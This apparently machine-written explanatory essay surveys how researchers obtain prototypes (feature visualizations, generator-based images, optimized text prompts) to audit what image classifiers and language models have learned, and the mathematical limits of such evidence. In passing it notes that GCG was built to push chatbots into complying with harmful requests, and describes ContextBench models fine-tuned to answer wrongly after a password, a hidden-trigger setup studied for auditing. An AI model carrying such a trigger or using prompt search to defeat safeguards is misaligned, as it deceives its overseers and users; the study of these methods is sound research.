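# Asking a model for prototypes to find out what concepts it has learned

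## What a prototype is and what an audit asks of it

In machine learning, a prototype is an example that stands for one of a model's concepts. A researcher either has the model produce it or optimizes it against the model. Researchers collect prototypes because they cannot read a large neural network directly. The network is made of millions or billions of numbers, and no single number shows what the network treats as a dumbbell or a harmless answer. Asking for an ideal example is an easy way to find out, provided that the example is consistent with how the model behaves the rest of the time.

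In June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka reported the method's best-known success in *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post about image-recognition networks. To check whether networks had learned the right features, they began with random noise and adjusted it step by step toward whatever a network scored as a given object, while keeping neighboring pixels correlated, as they are in photographs. A fork, for instance, needs a handle and two to four tines, but its color and size should not matter. The pictures for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but also the muscular arms of weightlifters. They concluded that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell" and guessed that the training photographs might never have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

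Mordvintsev and colleagues reported no test of that guess. They did not report how many training photographs had arms and how many didn't, or how the network classified a dumbbell lying on a gym floor. The missing gym floor result is the more serious gap, because several different rules fit the same pictures. The network might need both a dumbbell and an arm, in which case it would fail on the gym floor. The dumbbell might be enough, with an arm only raising an already high score, in which case the network would succeed on the gym floor and the arm would matter only in blurry or cluttered photographs. Or a flexed arm might be enough by itself, in which case the network would label a weightlifter holding a water bottle "dumbbell". An image optimized for the highest score would probably include an arm in all three cases.

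Later writers dropped the "maybe". A 2015 commentary in The Conversation, *What the dog fish and camel bird can tell us*, treats "the dumbbell requiring an arm" as a finding. *Dream Formulations and Deep Neural Networks* (2018) goes further and describes the network as "inaccurately making the classification", although the original post reports no misclassified photograph.

Checking the training pictures is not hard. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022), which groups images by the activity they cause inside a network, reports a similar case with the tench, a freshwater fish. Almost all the training photographs of tench turned out to show people holding the fish. That is good evidence about where a habit could come from, but finding out how the network labels a tench in a pond requires testing it on pictures of tench in ponds.

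### Classifiers, generators and language models

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. Much of the research on image prototypes uses classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs from the web. Its most widely used version has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training pictures, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). A generator works in the other direction, producing a sample to match a class name or description. A language model assigns a probability to any text or, equivalently, predicts what comes next. Chatbots write by making that prediction repeatedly, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

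An image classifier passes a picture through a stack of layers (ten to thirty in the networks of 2015). The early layers respond to edges and corners, the middle ones to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole objects. A unit is one measurable direction in the network, such as a single neuron or a channel, which is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image.

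The final layer gives each class a raw score, the logit. To turn logits into probabilities, a standard classifier raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

probability of class c = exp(logit of c) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph the logits 5 for dumbbell, 3 for barbell and 1 for hammer. The probabilities are then about 87%, 12% and 2%. A second image gets logits of 10, 9.5 and 1. Its dumbbell logit is twice as high, but its probability of "dumbbell" is only 62%, because its barbell logit is almost as high. So the image with the highest logit for a class need not be the one the model labels with most confidence, which makes the request "show me your ideal dumbbell" ambiguous.

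A model's concept is the rule it uses to sort inputs, whether or not that rule matches what people mean by the word. If a network's score for "dumbbell" depends on arms, arms are part of its concept of a dumbbell. Mucsányi and colleagues call such a feature a spurious cue, meaning that it appears with the label in the training data but doesn't make the label correct, like the highway behind a car. A classifier that relies on highways can still score very well on test photographs from the same source, since those cars are on highways too. An accuracy figure therefore doesn't satisfy auditors, who want to see the concept itself.

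### Four meanings of "prototype"

The word "prototype" comes from the psychology of categories, especially Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s. She used it for the members that people judge to be the clearest cases of a category. Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. But in *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch warned that to speak of "a prototype" is "simply a convenient grammatical fiction" for most everyday categories. Psychologists have measured how people rank a category's members from better to worse examples. Machine learning researchers, by contrast, mostly produce a single picture, which could be the best bird in at least four senses.

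The prototype of a bird could be the average bird. *Categorization* (Lupyan, 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a 1968 experiment in which Posner and Keele randomly moved the dots of a pattern and taught people to sort the distorted versions. Those people later classified the original pattern, which they had never seen, better than new distortions. A prototype can be an average in this case because the average of many dot patterns is another dot pattern. But averaging an ostrich and a hummingbird doesn't produce a plausible bird. Lupyan points out that robins are very typical birds but "hardly average".

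The prototype of a bird could be the most common bird, which by population is the chicken. For a model, the most common bird is the one that appears in the most training pictures, so the answer depends on what people like to photograph.

The prototype of a bird could also be the bird that is easiest to tell from everything else. Psychologists measure this with cue validity, which is how often a feature occurs with the category divided by how often it occurs at all. In a group of a hundred birds and a hundred mammals, all two hundred animals have eyes, so eyes have a cue validity of 0.5 for "bird" and don't help tell the two apart. Feathers have a cue validity of 1 because only the birds have them. These values depend on the alternatives. If the mammals were replaced with feathered dinosaurs, the cue validity of feathers would also be 0.5.

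Finally, the prototype could be whatever input gets the highest bird score. This input need not be a bird that exists or could exist. People do something similar with categories they build around a goal. *Ad Hoc Categories* (Barsalou, 2026) gives the example of foods to eat on a diet, where the ideal is zero calories. Foods closer to that ideal count as more typical, even though hardly any food reaches it.

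In human categories some of these meanings tend to agree. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had 400 students list the attributes of 120 things, twenty from each of six categories such as furniture and fruit. The items that other people had rated as most typical shared the most attributes with the rest of their category. In further experiments the typical items also shared the least with neighboring categories. Rosch and Mervis argued that for natural categories of concrete objects these two properties "should coincide rather than conflict", because people's categories follow how features cluster in the world. That argument is reasonable for chairs and fruit, but it does not carry over to a search through every possible arrangement of pixels, most of which look like nothing in the world.

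In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) try to combine two of the meanings. They define a model's prototype as the input with the highest logit for a class, provided that the activity it causes inside the network stays close to what natural images cause. In effect, they want the highest-scoring input and the average member to be the same picture. Whether a search can find such a picture has to be tested.

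This distinction affects how to interpret the arm on the dumbbell. Training rewards a classifier for telling classes apart, so an arm that appeared equally often with dumbbells, hammers and tennis rackets would help it very little. If an arm raises the dumbbell score, this suggests that it carries some information about the class. A generator learns to produce pictures like the ones it trained on, including anything common in them. AI Weirdness' *When data is messy* (2020), a blog post about a generator of ImageNet pictures, shows fish with many pink human fingers blended into their lower fins. The fingers are evidence that anglers hold up their catch for the camera, but only weak evidence that any classifier uses fingers to recognize a fish.

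### Fidelity

Fidelity is how well a prototype lets someone predict the model's output on new inputs, whether or not that output is right. If the network labels the water bottle "dumbbell", then "dumbbell" is the correct prediction.

The survey *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) finds that researchers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" more loosely, for how well an explanation captures a model's true behavior, with several formal versions. Some versions check for false negatives, which are features that matter to the model but are missing from the explanation. Others check for false positives, such as an arm that appears in the picture but makes no difference to the label. A prototype can have either kind of error, and both lead to bad predictions.

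Testing explanations by prediction is an older idea than current models. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) quotes a 2017 definition by Doshi-Velez and Kim, in which a person gets an explanation and an input and has to state the model's output. It matters that a person does the predicting. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) points out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, because anyone can run them and get the exact output, but no human can learn anything from reading them.

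A fair test also needs a baseline. People can often guess what a model will do with no explanation at all, since most models are right most of the time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, therefore compares predictions made with the explanation against predictions made without it. The same subtraction works for prototypes:

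value of a prototype = share of correct predictions with it − share of correct predictions without it

Tagade and Rumbelow carried out the part of such a test that was missing from the dumbbell example. They generated prototypes from ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, for two ImageNet classes. The prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, while the one for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, had only a faint face. From this they predicted that the network would recognize gowns more often on lighter-skinned people and would mistake mortarboards for gowns when there was a face under the cap. They then collected photographs from the internet to test both predictions.

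| Photographs | Correctly labeled |
|---|---|
| Gowns on lighter-skinned people | 72.5% |
| Gowns on darker-skinned people | 60% |
| Mortarboards without a face | 92.3% |
| Mortarboards with a face | 70.5% |

Both predictions came out in the right direction, but the gown result is less impressive. That comparison used 50 photographs per group, though the number scored must have been slightly different, since 72.5% of 50 is not a whole number. With groups of about that size, a gap of 12.5 points could easily be luck. Anyone who had heard that ImageNet over-represents light-skinned people, which Tagade and Rumbelow confirmed for this class, might also have made the same prediction without a prototype.

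The mortarboard result is better evidence. The gap is 22 points, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25 when a face was present, so the errors were of the kind the prototypes had suggested. People would probably not have guessed this without seeing the prototypes. However, the evidence covers only two classes out of a thousand, and Tagade and Rumbelow had no comparison group of people guessing without prototypes.

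### Three ways of asking

To get a prototype, an auditor can search for the input that maximizes a chosen unit or logit, as the Google team did. An auditor can also give a class name to a class-conditional generator and examine its outputs, or ask a language model in words, for instance for an example of a harmless reply to a question about medication.

Each of the three kinds of prototype may fail to predict behavior for a different reason. Optimization maximizes the same score the model uses to classify ordinary inputs, but it may produce an image unlike any the model will receive in use. A generator's samples are direct evidence about the generator, but any conclusion about a separate classifier needs an extra argument. A language model can both write examples and judge them, but it may use different rules for the two tasks.

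Even for people, the examples they give are a poor guide to what they will accept as members of a category. Rosch reports that people who list a category's members tend to name the most typical ones first. When asked for furniture, they say "chair" far more readily than "bookshelf", though few would deny that a bookshelf is furniture. In the ratings that Rosch and Mervis used, the telephone came last of twenty candidate pieces of furniture. Someone who saw only a list of chairs, sofas and tables could not tell whether people would count a telephone as furniture.

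## Optimizing an image or a text until the model responds most

In activation maximization, the method behind the dumbbell pictures, researchers hold a network's weights fixed and adjust a picture until a chosen unit's activation or a chosen logit is as large as they can make it. The resulting picture is called a feature visualization. When training a classifier, they instead adjust the weights until the network labels a fixed set of photographs correctly.

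The search usually starts from random noise. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The researcher passes this list through the network and notes the score. Backpropagation, the same calculation that drives training, then gives the gradient: how much the score would change if each of the 150,528 numbers went up slightly. The researcher nudges every number in the direction that raises the score, and starts over with the new picture:

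next x = x + η · ∇f(x)

Here x is the picture, f(x) is the score, ∇f(x) is the gradient and η sets the step size. After a few hundred steps, the score levels off. The result may not be the best possible picture, because the search only makes small improvements to the current picture and can stop at a local maximum even when a very different picture would score much higher.

When the target is a class, researchers usually maximize its logit rather than its probability, because a search could raise the probability of "dumbbell" just by making the picture less like a barbell.

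### Why the bare search produces static

In this bare form, the search tends to end in something like television static that still gets an enormous score, because the image has so many pixel values. Suppose that moving any one value across its full range would change the dumbbell logit by only 0.01, up for some values and down for others. Shifting every value by 1% of its range, in whichever direction raises the logit, would be invisible but would add 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. (In the earlier example with three classes, a lead of 2 over the runner-up was enough for a probability of 87%.) Drawing a dumbbell would raise the logit too, but thousands of pixels would have to change together, and when the image is noise, the gradient points only slightly toward such a change.

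Researchers therefore add regularizers. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, gives a typical recipe. The target was a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that re-describes a layer's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. Researchers call these features latents. Flovik's search maximized

φ(x) − λ₁ · ‖x‖² − λ₂ · TV(x)

where φ(x) is the latent's activation. The second term is the sum of the squared pixel values, so it penalizes extreme colors. TV stands for total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has only 1, so the third term favors the smoother row. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

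Before every step, Flovik also shifted the picture at random by up to 8 pixels and slightly rescaled and rotated it. Static raises the score only if each pixel is in exactly the right place, so a small shift removes its effect, while a picture of a golf ball still raises the score after being shifted. In Flovik's run for a "golf ball" latent, round shapes emerged from the noise first, then the ball's texture.

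Another remedy is to represent the picture differently. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to variations between neighboring pixels. With Fourier parameterization, the search adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixel values. If the researcher scales the waves so that the broad ones change most readily, each step alters large shapes more and fine detail less. Unlike a penalty, this doesn't rule out any picture or change any picture's score, and only affects which high-scoring picture the search is likely to find.

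The Google team behind the dumbbell pictures made DeepDream famous in 2015. It uses the same gradient, but starts from a photograph instead of noise and maximizes the response of a whole layer instead of one unit, typically measured as the sum of the layer's squared activations. Units that are already active dominate that sum, so each step strengthens whatever the layer has detected. If a cloud faintly resembles a bird, a step makes it more birdlike, which makes the layer's bird units more active and leads the next step to exaggerate the resemblance further. Because the result depends on the photograph as well as the network, DeepDream is a poor way to find out what a network has learned to associate with a particular word.

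### Borrowing an image generator

The most drastic remedy is to restrict the search to pictures that an image generator can produce. A generator G turns a list of numbers z into a picture, so the researcher maximizes f(G(z)) by adjusting z instead of the pixels. The gradient passes back through the classifier and then the generator. This solves the problem of static, because a good generator hardly ever produces it.

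All of these remedies make the picture easier to recognize, which is a problem if the picture is meant as evidence about the network. A viewer who recognizes a golf ball can't tell how much of it comes from the network's score and how much from the remedy. Remedies can also hide features the network relies on. If a classifier recognizes cats mainly by the fine texture of their fur, a smoothness penalty removes that texture and leaves a cat outline that the classifier hardly uses.

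Generators make this worse because they have learned what things look like. Suppose a generator learned from photographs in which someone is nearly always holding the dumbbell. Of the pictures it can make, the one that the classifier scores highest as a dumbbell will probably include an arm, even if the classifier ignores arms.

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, run into this problem. They use FLUX, a large text-to-image generator, to explain classifiers whose training pictures are unavailable, for instance because they are medical records. FLUX converts a written prompt into lists of numbers, called embeddings, before it draws anything. Borycki and colleagues keep FLUX fixed and adjust the embeddings to maximize a channel's purity:

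purity = the channel's activation where it is strongest / the combined size of all channels at that spot

The combined size is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. If one channel has an activation of 3 and the only other active channel has 4, the combined size is 5 and the first channel's purity is 3/5, or 0.6. Activations of 0.3 and 0.4 give the same purity. So these prototypes are pictures that activate one channel almost exclusively, but not necessarily strongly.

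Borycki and colleagues also give the search a large head start by choosing its starting prompt from the class names. They have FLUX draw each class by name and, for each channel, start with the name whose picture has the highest purity. A penalty keeps the embeddings close to this starting prompt. If the starting name is "tortoise", the finished prototype may contain a convincing tortoise simply because FLUX draws convincing tortoises.

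They write that their method "mathematically guarantees absolute faithfulness to the classifier's original predictions". This is true. To make high purity possible, they rotate the classifier's channels into new combinations, then undo the rotation in the final layer, so the outputs are identical. The accuracy of ResNet-34, a standard network, is 73.3% before and after. But the guarantee doesn't cover the pictures, which could still misrepresent what a channel responds to.

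Two of their results help show how much FLUX contributes. When they removed the purity term, the pictures drifted away from the concept, judging by eye from samples, so the classifier does have some influence. In a user study, they also compared prototypes that started from the best-matching class names with ones that started from random names. On ImageNet, participants picked the former as the better match for a photograph 73% of the time. The starting name would hardly matter if the classifier determined the final picture, but Borycki and colleagues count this result as a success, since it suggests that the explanations are informative. They do acknowledge a "generative prior bias", meaning that FLUX may fail on concepts far from anything it has learned to generate, so specialized fields would need their own generators.

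Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2025), in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, better separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's by comparing two pictures from the same generator. They train a new classifier on top of an existing one, so that every prediction passes through a set of concept activations (256 for a collection of bird photographs). Another network translates these activations into inputs for the generator, which redraws the original photograph. They then multiply one concept's activation by four, leave the others unchanged and have the generator redraw the picture. Anything the generator would have added anyway appears in both versions, so the viewer can concentrate on the difference. For the bronzed cowbird, quadrupling one concept's activation enlarged the bird's red eye.

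The subtraction is not perfect. Quadrupling a concept labeled "eye squint" in pictures of older people also made the faces more bearded. The concept may cover both features, or squints and beards may occur together in the faces the generator learned from, in which case the added beard is not evidence about the classifier.

Parekh and colleagues also measured how much faithfulness is lost by making the pictures look good. Faithfulness is how far the probability of the predicted class typically falls when they remove the most relevant concepts and redraw the picture. One term in their training rewards redrawn pictures that the original classifier labels the same way as the photograph. They varied the weight of this term on the bird pictures and measured faithfulness at each weight.

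| Weight on the classifier's label | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Visual distance from the photograph (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.520 |
| 0.1 | 0.146 | 0.545 |
| 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.607 |
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.634 |

With no weight on the label, the pictures resembled the photographs most, but removing the supposedly relevant concepts barely changed the prediction. Parekh and colleagues chose a weight of 0.1 because the birds looked noticeably worse at 0.2. They suspect that higher weights produce pictures with spurious features that the classifier picks up. An auditor might well prefer the pictures made with higher weights, since audits are largely meant to find spurious features.

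Another limitation is that the concepts belong to the new classifier, not the original. The new classifier labels 79.4% of the birds correctly and the original 80.6%, but two classifiers can be about equally accurate and still use different rules.

Flovik tests a latent by switching it off, a check that does not depend on how any picture looks. Editing the final weights to suppress a "church" latent reduced the classifier's accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely affected the other classes. Suppressing a "tower" latent, which was active for both churches and old column-shaped petrol pumps, reduced accuracy only on the petrol pumps. Such edits are good evidence that a latent matters to a class, but weaker evidence about what it detects, because accuracy would fall in the same way if Flovik had misread the picture.

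### From pixels to tokens

A search over text can't make small changes like brightening a pixel slightly, because a language model's input is a sequence of tokens and there is nothing between "dog" and "cat". The model turns each token into an embedding, and a researcher can follow the gradient there, but it usually leads to a point that is not the embedding of any token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, note that rounding to the nearest real token can lose the activation gained by the search. Researchers have shown with reward models that trying every possibility works for one-token prompts, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are more than 10⁵⁶ prompts of twelve tokens, which is too many to try.

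The usual solution treats the gradient as a list of suggestions. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, explain the trick behind it. Write a token as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that is present and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the model's table of embeddings gives the same result as looking up the token's row in the table. But a multiplication has a gradient and a lookup does not. One backward pass therefore yields a number for every possible token at every position:

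estimated gain from replacing token a with token b = gradient entry for b − gradient entry for a

The estimate is only approximate because the score doesn't change in a straight line from one token to the other. The search therefore has to test the promising swaps and keep the ones that improve the score. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which other researchers developed to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, does this with one prompt at a time.

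GCG's prompts are mostly gibberish, the textual counterpart of static. Thompson and colleagues extended it into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which maximizes

activation of the unit − λ · average cross-entropy of the prompt

Cross-entropy measures how unexpected each token is to a language model that has seen the tokens before it. Twelve-token snippets of the Pile, a large collection of text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues accept anything below 6 as plausible text. The right value of λ differs from unit to unit. EPO therefore uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10, in a loop:

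1. Start with eight prompts of twelve random tokens.
2. Use the gradient to shortlist 512 replacement tokens for each position in each prompt.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, replacing one token at a time with a token from the shortlist.
4. Out of these 256 variants, keep the best one for each value of λ, and go back to step 2.

The loop runs for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, it discards all prompts but one, which helps it move on when the prompts stop improving. It produces a range of prompts, from fluent ones with modest activations to garbled ones with high activations.

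Thompson and colleagues found two prompts for the same neuron whose ranking depends on λ. "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, while "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" has an activation of 10.13 and a cross-entropy of 7.68. With λ at 0.1, the garbled second prompt has the higher objective, 9.36 against 6.99. With λ at 1, the fluent first prompt has the higher objective, 3.86 against 2.45.

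The target can also be a logit. Thompson and colleagues looked for prompts that Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, would continue with "dog", by maximizing the lead of the logit for "dog" over that of the next most likely token. They had to ban "dog" from the prompt because the search otherwise often repeated it. One fairly fluent result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", with a lead of 0.97. If the last word is "a" instead of "your", "dog" is no longer the most likely continuation. The largest lead, 4.62, came from a prompt that begins with "canine" and degenerates into punctuation. From that prompt alone, people would learn only that the model connects "canine" with "dog", which is predictable.

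### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times, from different random starts, on one neuron in the tenth layer of Pythia-12B. The neuron responds to "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and the Spanish "ejemplo", as well as misspellings such as "Exsample" and "exmaple". They point out that one would have to scan a great deal of ordinary text to find a rare trigger like "exmaple".

Other prompts combine several triggers, such as "ie for example" or "example f.ie.". Thompson and colleagues infer that the neuron responds to several phrases and that its activation rises when more than one is present. People rarely write this way, so the top of the neuron's range is mostly of theoretical interest. But even at a cross-entropy of about 4, typical of real text, EPO's prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

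But the highest activation reached varied widely across the 60 runs, from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it varied from 0 to 8.6. Researchers who ran the search only once and reached 2.4 could not have known that the neuron's maximum was at least four times as high. A single prototype from EPO is therefore weak evidence of a unit's maximum activation. Repeated runs are practical, at least for one unit, since each takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

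EPO's advantage over searching existing text also depends on how strange the prompts are allowed to be. Thompson and colleagues tested this on random directions in the model's activity, 50 in each of seven layers. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached the highest values. With a limit of 6, a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile did slightly better.

### Two tests on Gemma 2 2B

Later studies compared such methods on many latents, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Latents are convenient targets because Neuronpedia, a public website, lists the real texts that activate each one most, and researchers can compare the optimized texts against these.

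Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, assembled 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, chosen to vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. They also improved EPO in two ways. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o periodically rewrites the prompts to be more natural. In EPO-Inpainting, the tokens that contribute most stay in place while another language model fills in the words around them. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o each latent's Neuronpedia description and real examples, and asked it to write a strongly activating text. The results below are for about a hundred Gemma latents and count only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

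| Source of the text | Average activation (strongest real example = 1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 |
| Real examples | 0.85 |
| GCG | 2.11 |
| EPO | 3.11 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 |

All three versions of EPO beat the real examples on roughly 95% of latents. Access to the model's internals evidently helps a great deal, since GPT-4o had a description of each latent and EPO had none. Some of the descriptions were wrong. Neuronpedia's description of one latent misled GPT-4o, while the EPO prompts showed that the latent mostly responds to the number "1". For another latent, the real examples suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations with famous people from the past.

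However, the range of 3 to 9 is generous. A cross-entropy of 9 means that the average token had a probability of about 1 in 8,000, and Thompson and colleagues set their cutoff at 6. Graham and colleagues chose the range to match human writing, and in a separate check, people's fluency ratings agreed closely with cross-entropy. Still, some of the texts included in these averages must be very odd.

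Other tasks in ContextBench show that a search can meet its target without being informative. In one, the search had to rewrite a sentence in a story so that the model would continue with a different word. In 8 of the 20 stories that Graham and colleagues inspected, EPO had just inserted the target word. In a story where economists were meant to find a healthcare plan "rash", it inserted "shingles" so that the model would continue with "rash" in the sense of a skin condition. Graham and colleagues also fine-tuned models to answer science questions wrongly after a password. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered one of two or three tokens. They think this is because the search gets no reward until the whole password is present, so it can't build the password up step by step.

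Cardoso and colleagues tested 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their method, ADAPT, builds its starting prompts by adding likely next tokens and keeping the most activating results. It then alternates between token swaps chosen using the gradient and swaps to which the model assigns high probability, and it keeps three groups of prompts separate so that they don't all converge on one idea. They scored each method by the ratio of its highest activation to the highest from a real example, and by where its prompt would rank among the top 15 real examples. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of latents and than EPO on 78.6%.

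In this comparison, EPO also lost to plain GCG on 63.2% of latents, whereas Graham and colleagues found that EPO won 92.4% of the time. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Cardoso and colleagues counted raw activation and ignored fluency, while Graham and colleagues excluded the garbled texts in which GCG does best. Cardoso and colleagues also gave GCG six independent attempts per latent and ran EPO for only 50 rounds, compared with 300 in the original study. Their results are stronger evidence that ADAPT beats GCG than that GCG beats EPO.

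They also investigated why the searches are so erratic. When they tested swaps from GCG's shortlist, tokens near the bottom raised the activation almost as often as tokens near the top, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. Runs from the same starting prompt typically reached final activations that differed by 20% of the strongest real example's activation.

Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluency is worth pursuing. On 50 mostly difficult latents, heavier fluency penalties led to lower activations. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the real examples). GCG's prompts scored no better with a fluency penalty than without one. Prompts with higher activations scored better, with a correlation of 0.645, and ADAPT's prompts scored best.

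This is encouraging, but the raters had an explanation of each latent and its real examples in front of them. It is much easier to see magnets in a garbled prompt after reading that the latent is about magnets. An auditor who uses a prototype to find out what a latent means doesn't have that explanation. Graham and colleagues also want fluent text because it is more likely to turn up when people use the model. A garbled prompt may be enough to name a latent but useless for predicting when the latent will be active in ordinary conversation.

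### Units with several meanings

Even a perfect search would return only the top of a unit's activation range. Pythia's "example" neuron is almost exclusively about examples when its activation is above 5, but Thompson and colleagues found that many unrelated prompts also activate it below 5. The prototype, which has an activation of 10, does not show these other uses. If the neuron's activation is mostly below 5 in ordinary text, the prototype does not represent its usual behavior. Another neuron they examined, in layer 3, had no clear meaning even at its highest activations. It responded to words like "nodal" and "subsystem", to list markers such as "1:", and to "depending".

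The standard view has been that many neurons respond to "mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs" (Anthropic, 2023). The best-known example is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. This is why researchers train sparse autoencoders and optimize inputs to activate their latents instead of neurons.

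*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who had long held the standard view, attributes the confusing neurons in Inception v1 mainly to flaws in its architecture, and says weak interpretability tools made the problem look worse. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review).

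If that is right, the old feature visualizations of this neuron were accurate, but people misinterpreted them as showing two objects when the network had learned one shape. The natural test is to show the network V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car.

Other work from 2026 also favors neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder latents. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, says that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

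Cammarata's essay had a mixed reception. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. So even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, the prototype of any one neuron would account for less of what a larger model does.

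Even if Cammarata's claim is right, a single prototype can miss part of what a neuron responds to. As inneratom-ai restates it, the claim is that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. A researcher would therefore need at least two prototypes per neuron, one for the highest activation and one for the lowest. A pole can also have other jobs besides its main one. Tigges and colleagues give the example of a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second use for tornadoes. A search for its maximum could easily return Colorado every time. To find the tornadoes, a researcher would also have to look at texts that activate the neuron only moderately, as researchers who explain neurons from real examples often do.

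## What mathematics says a maximum can reveal

A better search may not solve the problem of missing a neuron's second use. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied how much even a perfect search could reveal. They imagine a user who receives the inputs with the highest and lowest scores, along with both scores, and must predict the score of another input. The score could be a unit's activation or a class probability, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the user may reason from this information in any way. The researchers prove that, for nearly every kind of function, the user can't be sure of doing better than by always guessing the midpoint of the two scores.

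The reason is easier to see with one number than with 150,528. Let x be the fraction of a dumbbell that is visible in a photograph. Two networks each have a score that increases with x, from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. In the "late" network, the score rises slowly to 0.05 at x = 0.95, then steeply to 1. In the "early" network, it rises steeply to 0.95 at x = 0.05, then slowly to 1. Both networks have the same prototype, a fully visible dumbbell with a score of 1. But when half the dumbbell is hidden, the late network's score is about 0.03 and the early network's is about 0.97. A user who guesses 0.5 is wrong by about 0.47 for either network, and any other guess is wrong by more than that for one of them.

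The general proof works the same way. Given any highest and lowest point, Geirhos and colleagues construct two functions that share them. Halfway between the two points, one function is at the bottom of its range and the other is at the top, so any prediction the user makes there is off by at least half the range for one of the two functions.

Looking at real photographs instead of optimized pictures doesn't help, because two simple functions can have the same five or ten highest-scoring photographs and still behave differently on pictures very close to those photographs.

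### What the user would have to know already

Geirhos and colleagues consider three standards of success. The user might have to predict the score exactly, predict it within some margin, or say only whether it is nearer the highest score or the lowest. The user can't meet even the easiest standard with the dumbbell networks, since 0.03 is near the lowest score and 0.97 is near the highest. The table shows whether success is guaranteed for ten classes of function, depending on what the user knows in advance.

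| What the user knows about the function | Exact or approximate score | Nearer the top or the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to fit data | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of straight (affine) pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
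| It is convex (it only curves upward) | No | No |
| It is affine, with several variables | No | No |
| It is affine, with one variable | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

An affine function multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. With one variable, its graph is a straight line, which two points determine. With two variables, two points are no longer enough. For example, a picture with two pixels, a and b, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), could be scored by 0.9a + 0.1b or by 0.1a + 0.9b. Both scores are lowest for an all-black picture and highest for an all-white one, but if only pixel a is white, the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.1. The maximum shows that both weights are positive, but not how large they are.

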